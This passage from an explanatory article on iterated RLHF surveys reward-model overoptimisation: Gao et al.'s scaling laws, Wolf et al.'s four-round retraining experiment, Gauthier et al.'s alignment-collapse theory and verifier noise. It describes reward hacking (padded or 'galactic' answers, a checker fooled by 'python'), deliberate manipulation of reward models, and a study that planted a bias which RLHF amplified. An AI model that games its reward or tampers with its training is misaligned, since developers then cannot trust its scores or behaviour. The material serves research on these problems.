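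Labels also become less informative as the policy improves. At Meta, the share of pairs that raters judged almost equal rose sharply over the 14 batches. The helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choice on 55% of these pairs, compared with 81% of pairs with a clear winner. At Anthropic, the final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the initial model and 67% on those from the weekly policies. Each later round therefore needs more comparisons to improve the reward model by the same amount.

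### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls iterated retraining effective but "expensive and time-consuming". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that developers of production systems rarely make a single pass and instead keep updating preference data and reward models. It names no developers, and the technical reports below do not cover current models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

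Some developers still collect human preferences but use them only for tasks without checkable answers. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple describes training a reward model on a large set of human comparisons and using it to improve general helpfulness, with rule-based rewards for mathematics and visual reasoning. Its graders disagreed on 20–30% of the pairs in a sample, usually because the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver describes combining the two kinds of reward in every training batch. This prevented the slight decline in reasoning that Naver saw when it ran RLHF after training on checkable answers.

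Others have dropped the reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts with answers that a program could check. Its developers chose these prompts so that they would "never have to train a separate reward model", whose errors might drown out the useful signal. Such tasks have no learned evaluator to retrain, but a policy can still exploit a badly written check.

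For open-ended tasks, a published reward model can replace new labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source groups usually lack the resources to collect fresh human feedback. They train a preference model on public datasets at the start and use it to evaluate the policy's new answers in each round. This gives the policy fresh training data every round but leaves the preference model's errors in place.

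*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model. It trains the policy on prompts from the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, without using the responses or human preferences. The developers subtract a length penalty from the reward to guard against the well-known exploit of writing longer responses. They also track a reward-model score on separate prompts every five training steps. This score can show whether the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but it would not reveal an exploit that the reward model rates highly.

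## A controlled test: four rounds of reward-model retraining

Anthropic's and Meta's results don't show how much the retraining contributed, and testing one change at a time with human raters would be expensive. Researchers avoid that cost by replacing the raters with a large reward model, called a gold reward model. They treat its scores as the true quality of an answer, much as the Atari researchers treated the hidden game score.

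### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method at OpenAI to study frozen reward models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. The experiment had three steps:

1. The starting policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked whichever it scored higher as the better one.
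2. The researchers fitted a smaller reward model, called the proxy, to these labels and froze it.
3. They optimised against the proxy and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which describes the same method, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate this.

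One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose among 10 sampled answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results on individual questions are noisy, however. When the proxy chose among 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model's scores are correct by definition in these experiments, even where a reader would disagree.

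### Where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was the rejection sampling that Anthropic and Meta also used, here called best-of-n sampling because the proxy picks the best of n answers. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve for the gold score R to each:

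$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Broadly, α reflects the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β reflects the growing damage from the proxy's errors.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold scores well. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

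The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The score falls back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.5 throughout, to show the curve's shape.

| KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
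| 5 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 200 | −0.42 | 0.70 |

With β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 near 20 nats and becomes negative after about 150. Lowering β by 15% moves the peak to about 49 nats and keeps the score positive well past 200. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore make a large difference to a policy that trains for a long time.

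In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, though they affected the coefficients less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely changed the loss (0.684, against 0.686 for one pass), but training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

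A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the highest gold score it could reach, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may be too tight or too loose for the other.

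### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues did not retrain their proxies during policy training, but they calculated what retraining might achieve. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, their combined gain is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

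Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With the coefficients from the table (β = 0.2), four rounds covering 100 nats in total would reach 3.17, compared with 0.39 for one round. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the same distance is split into more of them. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds are shorter than some minimum distance, which they did not measure.

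The extra gain comes only from the β term. If half the variation in a proxy's scores is noise unrelated to quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Choosing higher-scoring answers still helps, so this noise flattens the curve without turning it downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In their calculation, retraining limits this problem but doesn't change the effect of the noise.

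The calculation also assumes that each policy continues from the previous one and that every round stops early. If each round in the example instead ran to 200 nats, it would lose 0.42 and four rounds would lose about 1.7, so whether continuing helps depends on how far each round goes.

### The four-round experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining directly. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the reward models 70 or 160 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulated experiments of this kind. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

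1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on the labels, always starting from the same base model.
4. A policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps.

Every 300 steps, the researchers used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 separate instructions. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, a tenth of Anthropic's, so it hardly restrained the policies.

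Most variants had eight runs with different random seeds. Each run took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics chip, plus about 18 hours for the gold model to score the results.

The steps leave three choices open:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| labels for the reward model | the newest 1,000; all labels so far; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| reward for the policy | the newest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all the reward models' scores; one model with averaged parameters |
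| starting point for the policy | the original model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters |

The original model here is the one trained only to imitate example answers. Anthropic similarly restarted every policy from the same initial model in its weekly rounds.

### What four rounds corrected

The first round reproduced the curve found by Gao and colleagues, in which gold scores rose and then collapsed, turning negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, with the policy restarting from the original model, gold scores stayed positive at those distances under every method of choosing labels. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round.

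Most of the improvement came early, with gains shrinking after three rounds for most variants, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant after the fourth. Lambert argues that RLHF can never fully solve this problem because its reward comes from a learned model. Wolf and colleagues note that the known conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model do not generally hold here, since a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy.

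Average scores can hide errors on the answers that matter most to a policy in training, which are the ones with unusually high scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of scores. They rescaled the scores of each reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(r, r')] + E[k(s, s')] - 2E[k(r, s)]$$

Here r and r′ are gold scores of randomly drawn answers, s and s′ are scores from the trained reward model, and k is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is zero when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

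In every round, this discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far enough, and it rose fastest in the first round. Distribution shift would explain this pattern.

A low discrepancy is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure ignores which answer received which score. If the gold scores were symmetric around zero and a reward model reversed the sign of each one, the two distributions would match while every ranking was wrong. The policies' gold scores are better evidence.

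### Fresh labels and more labels

A reward model that keeps all labels has both newer labels and more of them by the fourth round. The other ways of choosing labels help separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. The table compares the runs in which the policy restarted from the original model.

| Reward model | Labels | Policies that wrote the answers | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
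| first round | 1,000 | original model | negative past about 200 nats |
| fourth round, newest labels only | 1,000 | third round's policy | stays positive |
| fourth round, sample from all rounds | 1,000 | original model and three later policies | stays positive, slightly higher |
| fourth round, all labels | 4,000 | original model and three later policies | stays positive, highest from 50 to 200 nats |

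The variant with only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence that fresh labels help, because it avoided the collapse with no more labels than the first round had. Its labels were for outputs from a policy that had trained for 6,000 steps, by which point any exploit would have been common enough to show up in the comparisons, as in the toy example.

The last two rows show the effect of label quantity. Both reward models were trained on answers from every round, but the one with four times as many labels did better. Mixing old and new answers while keeping the total number of labels the same helped only slightly. Including each instruction only once in the sample also had a modest effect.

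The variant that kept only the newest labels had four runs instead of eight because computing was limited. Wolf and colleagues averaged scores within bands of KL divergence, so the averages at large divergences include only the runs that reached them. The collapse in the first round is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the small difference between using the newest labels and using the mixed sample may not be.

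The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the original model alone, so it shows that fresh labels can prevent the collapse, but not that they are necessary. Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels from the starting policy reduce overoptimisation. The experiment also started with only 1,000 labels, fewer than the roughly 2,000 at which their proxies started to learn. The models and training settings were different, but some of the advantage of keeping all labels may come from starting with so few.

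*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect of the number of comparisons, M, with larger models. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly as √log M.

Their theoretical model explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose the true worth of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy can do no better than to choose the best of them that suits the prompt. The best of N such draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. A KL divergence of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Together these limits give

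$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, moving further cannot help without more labels.

Under this law, the label counts would partly explain the diminishing returns that Wolf and colleagues saw. As the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 labels, √log M increases by 0.13, then 0.07, then 0.05. The second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth, even if every label is equally useful.

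Aouad and colleagues assume, however, that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. They leave labels collected from a changing policy to future work, so their law covers the value of more labels but not of fresh ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical study, separates the two benefits. It links more relevant labels to a better fit on the answers already covered, and labels closer to the policy's own answers to a smaller mismatch during training. It gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

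### Combining reward models

Training on every label takes more compute each round, so Wolf and colleagues looked for ways to carry information forward with less. They tried averaging the scores or the parameters of the reward models from all rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method clearly beat using the newest model alone.

The combinations worked better at 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, taking the mean or the lowest of the models' scores came close to the result of keeping all labels. When the lowest score is used, an exploit works only if every model scores it highly. Both methods avoid reusing labels, but they need more computing because every reward model has to run on every answer during policy training.

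### Continuing or restarting the policy

When a policy continued from its overoptimised predecessor, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. These runs trained their reward models on a fixed-size sample of labels. When the policy restarted from the original model with labels sampled the same way, its results improved every round, so the difference came from the starting point.

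Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long training, which had made the policy's answers less varied. As with the padded answers in the toy example, a corrected reward model can't reward good answers that the policy almost never writes.

Blending parameters was a compromise. The next policy started from

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1 - \eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

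where θ stands for the parameters and η sets how much of the last round's training to keep. At η = 1 the policy simply continues. The blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but they did not recover in the runs where overoptimisation had been severe. Neither method beat restarting.

Restarting also has a drawback. Gao and colleagues add up the gains from successive rounds because each policy builds on the last. A restarted policy loses those gains and benefits only from a better reward model, like a move from the left column of gold scores to the right in the earlier table. Wolf and colleagues accept that restarting limits how far the policy can go, and they suggest that blending might catch up after more rounds.

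The Atari policies continued through all 500 rounds and usually recovered from drops in score, but their rounds were so short that new labels could arrive before an exploit took over. Wolf and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps against one reward model, which was long enough for collapse in the first round. They stress early stopping for developers who don't restart the policy. However, they did not vary round length, and a test with many short rounds might favour continuing.

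### Evidence from 2026

No replication of the four-round experiment with larger models appears to have been published by October 2026. Some newer studies test parts of it.

Baldo and colleagues found the same problem with frozen reward models at a larger scale. They trained a policy with 35 billion parameters and measured quality with outside benchmarks instead of a gold model. In clinical counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 steps. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and almost all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic". The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks.

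Their retraining experiment, in which a new policy found mostly different exploits, seems less encouraging than the four-round results, but it tested a single round with no new human judgement. In the four-round experiment, the gold model labelled every new pair independently.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, studied policies that continue training after their reward model is changed. They started with six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already trained for 600 steps. The original reward model overrated these policies' answers by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the gold score. The researchers then continued training with altered reward models, for 54 runs in all.

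They could forecast the policy's reaction from answers it had already written. A feature of the answers, such as length, changes in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward across answers to the same prompt. If the new reward model raises the scores of the longer answers to each prompt, the policy will write longer answers. This forecast explained 82% of the measured change in behaviour after 200 steps for the designed alterations, and 66% for three real upgrades of the reward model.

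Forecasting overoptimisation was harder. For the first 30 steps, the method ranked the altered reward models almost correctly by how much they would widen the gap between the policy's reward and its gold score. By step 200, the ranking of the designed alterations had reversed, although the real upgrades kept their order. A developer who compares two retrained reward models in a short trial could therefore choose the one that does worse in a full round. Forecasting this gap also requires gold scores, which a developer would have to get from a stronger judge.

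### A labeller that is never fooled

The policies in the four-round experiment were far smaller than commercial chatbots. Wolf and colleagues justify this partly by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly moved the peak, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, with frozen reward models. A more capable policy might find exploits that a 410-million-parameter one could not, or recover more easily from bad behaviour it had learned. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold once a model can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

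Like the Atari game score, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the final policy, which made the labels unusually favourable to retraining. Human raters make mistakes, though random mistakes may not matter much. In some tests, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed about a third of the labels, but the attainable score still grew roughly as √log M.

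Mistakes that all go in one direction, like those of the toy example's raters who liked padding, are a different problem. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it doesn't capture such mistakes. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model can't reproduce that failure because its score defines what counts as good.

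## When retraining fails to remove an exploit: a 2026 analysis

In the four-round experiment, overoptimisation fell as the reward models improved. But in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue that under the standard procedure, a policy can keep exploiting its reward model however often developers retrain it. In their simulations, this happens even when the labels are correct. The policy writes the answers that the reward model trains on next, so every change to the policy also changes its future evaluator.

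### A leader and a follower

Gauthier and colleagues treat iterated retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The leader is the process that updates the policy, and the follower is the process that retrains the reward model. With θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's, the game is

$$\max_{\theta} F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta, \phi)$$

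J is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers, minus the KL penalty. L is the reward model's error on those answers, so φ*(θ) is the reward model developers would get by training on them until the error stopped falling. The leader's objective F is therefore the score the policy would get from an evaluator already retrained on its answers. This fits projects that train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. It fits online retraining less well, because both models change a little at a time.

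A small change in the policy affects F in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how the score would change if the reward model stayed fixed. The second, the steering term, measures how the new answers would change the next reward model and how that would change the policy's score. Standard RLHF algorithms use only the first term.

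Suppose a policy writes padded answers, worth 0, in a share p of cases, and ordinary answers, worth 1, in the rest. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly. It scores padded answers at 3(1 − p), so it overrates them less as they take up more of its training data. The mean score is then 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p). Its gradient in p has two terms, 3(1 − p) − 1 from the change in the policy and −3p from the change in the reward model's scores.

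| Padded share | Score of a padded answer | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Total | Mean true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 1.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training adds padding until padded answers score no higher than unpadded ones, which happens at 67% padding. Padding stays at that level because, with less of it, the next reward model would overrate it again. Training on the total gradient stops at 33% padding.

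Following the total gradient halves the padding but doesn't remove it, because F is still a predicted score. Gauthier and colleagues accept that a higher F doesn't necessarily mean better answers. They still expect the game's equilibrium to be better aligned, because it keeps the policy producing answers that the reward model has seen often and scores more accurately.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when ordinary training fails to reach that equilibrium. In their account, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. They conclude that leaving out the steering term "inevitably" leads to collapse.

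The padding example supports only part of this claim, because the exploit survives every round of retraining but scores lower after each one. Retraining can make an error worse only if something stops the reward model from learning from correct labels.

Including the steering term could also create a new kind of exploit. The exact term measures how learning from one answer would change the scores of all the policy's answers. A policy could therefore gain by writing a few excellent long answers, if these trained the reward model to favour length and so raised the scores of many poor long ones. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced a related effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model to show a bias mainly in its better answers. RLHF amplified the bias because comparisons show which answer is better but not why, and repeated retraining reduced it only with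 a loss of quality.

### Correcting the score in advance

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's reward. Computing the term exactly would mean inverting a matrix with one row per reward-model parameter, which is impractical for large networks. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ignore the matrix and consider only how learning from an answer would change that answer's own score.

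Let r be the reward model's score for an answer and U its true worth. If the reward model takes one training step on the squared error ½(r − U)², the score changes by roughly the step size times −(r − U)g. Here g is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters, so it measures how easily training moves the score. Adding this change to the original score, with a weight γ in place of the step size, gives

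$$\text{score} = r - \gamma\,(r - U)\,g$$

With γ = 1 and g = 0.5, an exploit with r = 8 and U = 2 gets 8 − 6 × 0.5 = 5. A sound answer with r = U = 6 keeps its score of 6 because there is no error to correct, so it now ranks above the exploit instead of below it. An underrated answer with r = 5 and U = 9 rises to 7 and beats both.

The formula is equivalent to (1 − γg)r + γgU, a weighted average of the reward model's score and the true worth, with equal weights in the example. A policy trained on this score therefore learns partly from the true answer, which the ordinary method uses only to retrain the reward model. This matters for the experiments because the strongest results come from runs that supplied U.

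U is unknown in real projects, so the version of the paper dated 7 May 2026 dropped the error and penalised g alone. With the numbers above, the exploit would still score higher, at 7.5 against 5.5 for the sound answer. The penalty helps only where training easily changes the exploits' scores.

A later version uses the reward model's most recent update to estimate the error. If the update reduced an answer's lead over a reference answer, the method treats that answer as having been overrated. Gauthier and colleagues call this the lookahead correction.

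### The ten-dimensional simulation

In the main simulation, an answer is a point in a ten-dimensional space. Its true worth is 10 at one target point and falls away smoothly in every direction. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 1,400 parameters. Training runs for 4,000 rounds:

1. The policy takes 15 gradient steps to raise its reward, minus a cost for moving away from the origin that plays the part of the KL penalty.
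2. The simulation draws five new answers from the policy and labels them with their true worth.
3. The reward model trains on the latest 50 labelled answers.

The policy trained in the ordinary way first moved towards the target and then drifted away, while the policy trained on the corrected score converged on it. Over five random seeds, the corrected method reached higher true worth on average, and penalising g alone gave a smaller improvement. The corrected runs had U in their reward throughout, so they show that the formula works when the true worth is known. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind it, since any reward that included U would tend to pull the policy towards the target.

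### Why correct labels left the errors in place

The reward model in the simulation went wrong even though every label was exact, and a simpler version of the problem shows how this can happen.

Suppose an answer is a single number y, worth 10 at y = 2 and less on either side. The reward model can only score an answer as w × y, where w is an adjustable weight. The policy maximises that score minus a penalty of 0.1y², so it chooses y = 5w. After each round, the reward model raises w if the chosen answer was worth more than predicted and lowers it if the answer was worth less. The table uses the worth curve and penalty from Gauthier and colleagues' simulation with a linear reward model, reduced to one dimension.

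| Policy's answer | Predicted score | True worth | Effect of the label on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | raises it |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10.0 | raises it |
| 3 | 1.8 | 7.4 | raises it |
| 3.96 | 3.1 | 3.1 | none |
| 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 | lowers it |

The reward model predicts 0.8 for the ideal answer, which is worth 10. It can raise this prediction only by making its line steeper, which also raises the scores of larger answers, so the policy overshoots. The policy settles on an answer near 3.96, where the prediction is exactly right but the answer is worth less than a third of the ideal one.

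At that point, more labels on the policy's current answers can't help, because the reward model already scores those answers correctly. It is wrong about the direction in which answers improve. Keeping an old label for the answer 2 wouldn't be enough either, since no single weight scores the answer 2 at 10 and the answer 3.96 at 3.1. Gauthier and colleagues prove a general form of this result for linear reward models. Under conditions that include small learning steps, the policy stays on a line fixed by the reward model's initial parameters and stops beyond the best point on that line.

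The network in the ten-dimensional simulation can represent curves, so it isn't limited in the same way, but it can still be too small. Gauthier and colleagues varied its size and found that collapse was more pronounced when the reward model had little capacity relative to the true utility it had to learn. This is evidence against the word "inevitably", because giving the evaluator more capacity reduces the problem without changing how the policy is trained.

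They also varied how many labelled answers the reward model kept. Keeping the full history helped substantially, but keeping only the latest 1 to 500 answers did not do so reliably. A run produces 20,000 labelled answers, so by the end the standard window of 50 holds 0.25% of them.

A short window is especially limiting here because the policy's answers become more alike as the simulation reduces their random variation from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. Late in a run, the latest 50 answers are nearly identical, so the reward model can probably learn a lot from them about the value of one point but very little about which direction is better. Older answers, from when the policy was elsewhere, provide that comparison.

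These ablations suggest a narrower claim than the theory makes. Retraining on correct labels can fail if the reward model is too small to fit them or discards the ones that would show its mistake. A developer could address both causes by using a larger reward model and keeping labels for longer. The four-round experiment also did best when its reward models kept every label.

### The language-model test

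Gauthier and colleagues then tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters. The evaluator was an existing open reward model. Training ran for 500 iterations, each on one prompt:

1. The policy writes eight short answers, and a frozen copy of the original Llama model writes a reference answer.
2. The ordinary method selects the answer with the highest reward-model score. The corrected methods add their correction to each score before selecting.
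3. The reward model trains on a comparison of the selected answer with the reference. The frozen Llama model supplies the label.
4. The policy trains to reproduce the selected answer.

For these comparisons, the error in the correction is the reward model's predicted probability that an answer beats the reference, minus the frozen model's probability. One corrected method used the frozen model's probabilities, which this test treats as the true preferences. The other estimated the error with the lookahead method.

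The researchers then compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model Qwen3.5-9B judged pairs of answers that were not labelled by policy.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrected with true preferences, against ordinary | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
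| corrected with lookahead estimates, against ordinary | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| true preferences, against lookahead estimates | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The advantage with true preferences is too large to attribute to chance in the judging. The lookahead result is less certain, because a gap of 242 to 201 or wider would appear about 6% of the time if the two policies were equally good. On the 59 questions designed to mislead or to invite flattery, the lookahead policy won 21 comparisons and lost 17, which is weak evidence of improvement.

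The lookahead estimates were fairly accurate, with the same sign as the true error for about 93% of the candidate answers. The correction changed which answer the method selected in 224 of the 500 iterations. Neither correction noticeably changed accuracy on general knowledge tests, which was about 49% for all three policies.

In the May version, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the method with true preferences won 56.6% of untied comparisons, and the method that penalised g alone won 50.9%, barely above chance. The size of the advantage may therefore depend on the judge and the details of the set-up.

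### How much the true preferences explain

The method with true preferences had more information than the ordinary method. To correct the scores, it used the frozen model's preference on all eight candidates, or 4,000 comparisons over the run, while the ordinary method used 500, one for each selected answer. The three-way comparison does not include a policy that selects the candidate the frozen model preferred most, which would show how much of the gain came from this extra information.

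The frozen model's preferences are also an odd stand-in for human judgement. It scores an answer by how predictable the words are to it, so answers it would probably have generated itself score well. The policy started as a copy of the same model, so favouring these preferences pulls the policy back towards its starting point, as a KL penalty does. This may explain some of the advantage. Giving the ordinary method a stronger KL penalty and comparing again would test this.

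The judge's instructions to punish confident false statements may also have helped, since they favour a policy that declines to answer. The policy corrected with true preferences sometimes declined to answer even easy questions. When asked to complete the name of the Gulf state that begins with "United", it replied that it had no information about such a country, while the other two policies named the United Arab Emirates.

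The reward model had little chance to learn because Gauthier and colleagues trained only its final layer, which combines features computed by the rest of the network. If those features don't distinguish an exploit from a sound answer, the final layer can't be trained to do so. The researchers also updated this layer only once every four iterations, or 125 times in all. The test therefore compares the corrections with a weak form of retraining, and training the whole network might have removed more exploits without the corrections.

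The researchers call the language-model experiment a proof of concept. They used one random seed and ran it on a laptop in about ten hours. The experiment also doesn't show collapse directly, because they compared the three trained policies only with one another, not with the starting model.

### The convexity assumption

The two-part gradient assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. There is then exactly one best set of parameters, which shifts smoothly as the policy changes. Without strong convexity, the reward model may have several equally good responses to the same policy, and a small change in the policy could make retraining jump from one to another. The steering term would then have no single value.

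Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked their small network every 50 rounds of a 4,000-round run, and at all 81 checkpoints the loss curved downwards in at least one direction.

They also compared the steering correction with and without the curvature matrix along the same run. The two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions). This supports ignoring the matrix in practice, at least for a network of this size. It doesn't fix the problem with the theory, because both versions start from a formula that assumes a single best response.

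### Other two-level accounts

Other researchers had already described RLHF as a two-level game, but they differ on which model leads. Gauthier and colleagues follow STA-RLHF, a 2024 system, in making the policy the leader. Their contribution is to work out the steering term and turn it into a correction to the policy's reward.

In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024), Shen, Yang and Chen reverse the order, putting the reward model at the upper level and the policy's training at the lower one. A developer would then choose a reward model by how well it would match human preferences on the answers that a policy trained on it would write. This addresses distribution shift by changing the evaluator instead of discouraging the policy from exploiting it. The method also adds a penalty, but its purpose is to merge the two levels into one optimisation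 problem.

*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) uses the same reversed order and does not require convexity at the lower level. But its lower level is the policy's training, whereas Gauthier and colleagues need convexity for the reward model's training, so their account of alignment collapse still depends on that assumption.

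## Retraining a reward model on answers that can be checked

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can label a policy's solutions without relying on human judgement. The label covers only the final answer, and only if the program can read it. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such labels to keep retraining a reward model while a policy trained on its scores. They compared this method, also called Cooper, with a frozen reward model and with the checking program alone.

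### Why a checker misses correct answers

Their checker, Math-Verify, looks for the final answer in a solution and tests whether it equals the reference answer. A wrong solution rarely passes by accident. But the program rejects everything it can't match, including correct answers it fails to find or parse. Hong and colleagues tested it on VerifyBench, a benchmark of solutions labelled right or wrong, alongside Qwen3-4B, a language model that judged the same solutions against the reference answer.

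| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 345 of 549 | 15 of 549 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 543 of 549 | 58 of 549 | 90% |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for the effect of such errors on training. Let r* be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of correct ones that it rejects. If errors depend on nothing else about the solution, the average reward is

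$$E[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The factor in brackets is the gap in average reward between correct and wrong solutions. It is 0.60 for Math-Verify on this benchmark and 0.88 for Qwen3-4B, so the language model would give the stronger training signal.

If a checker accepts a certain kind of wrong solution, the policy can learn to write more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy finished with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Rejecting correct answers in an unusual format is less dangerous, because the policy loses some reward and may switch to the accepted format. Math-Verify's errors are mostly of this second kind.

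### How Cooper builds its training pairs

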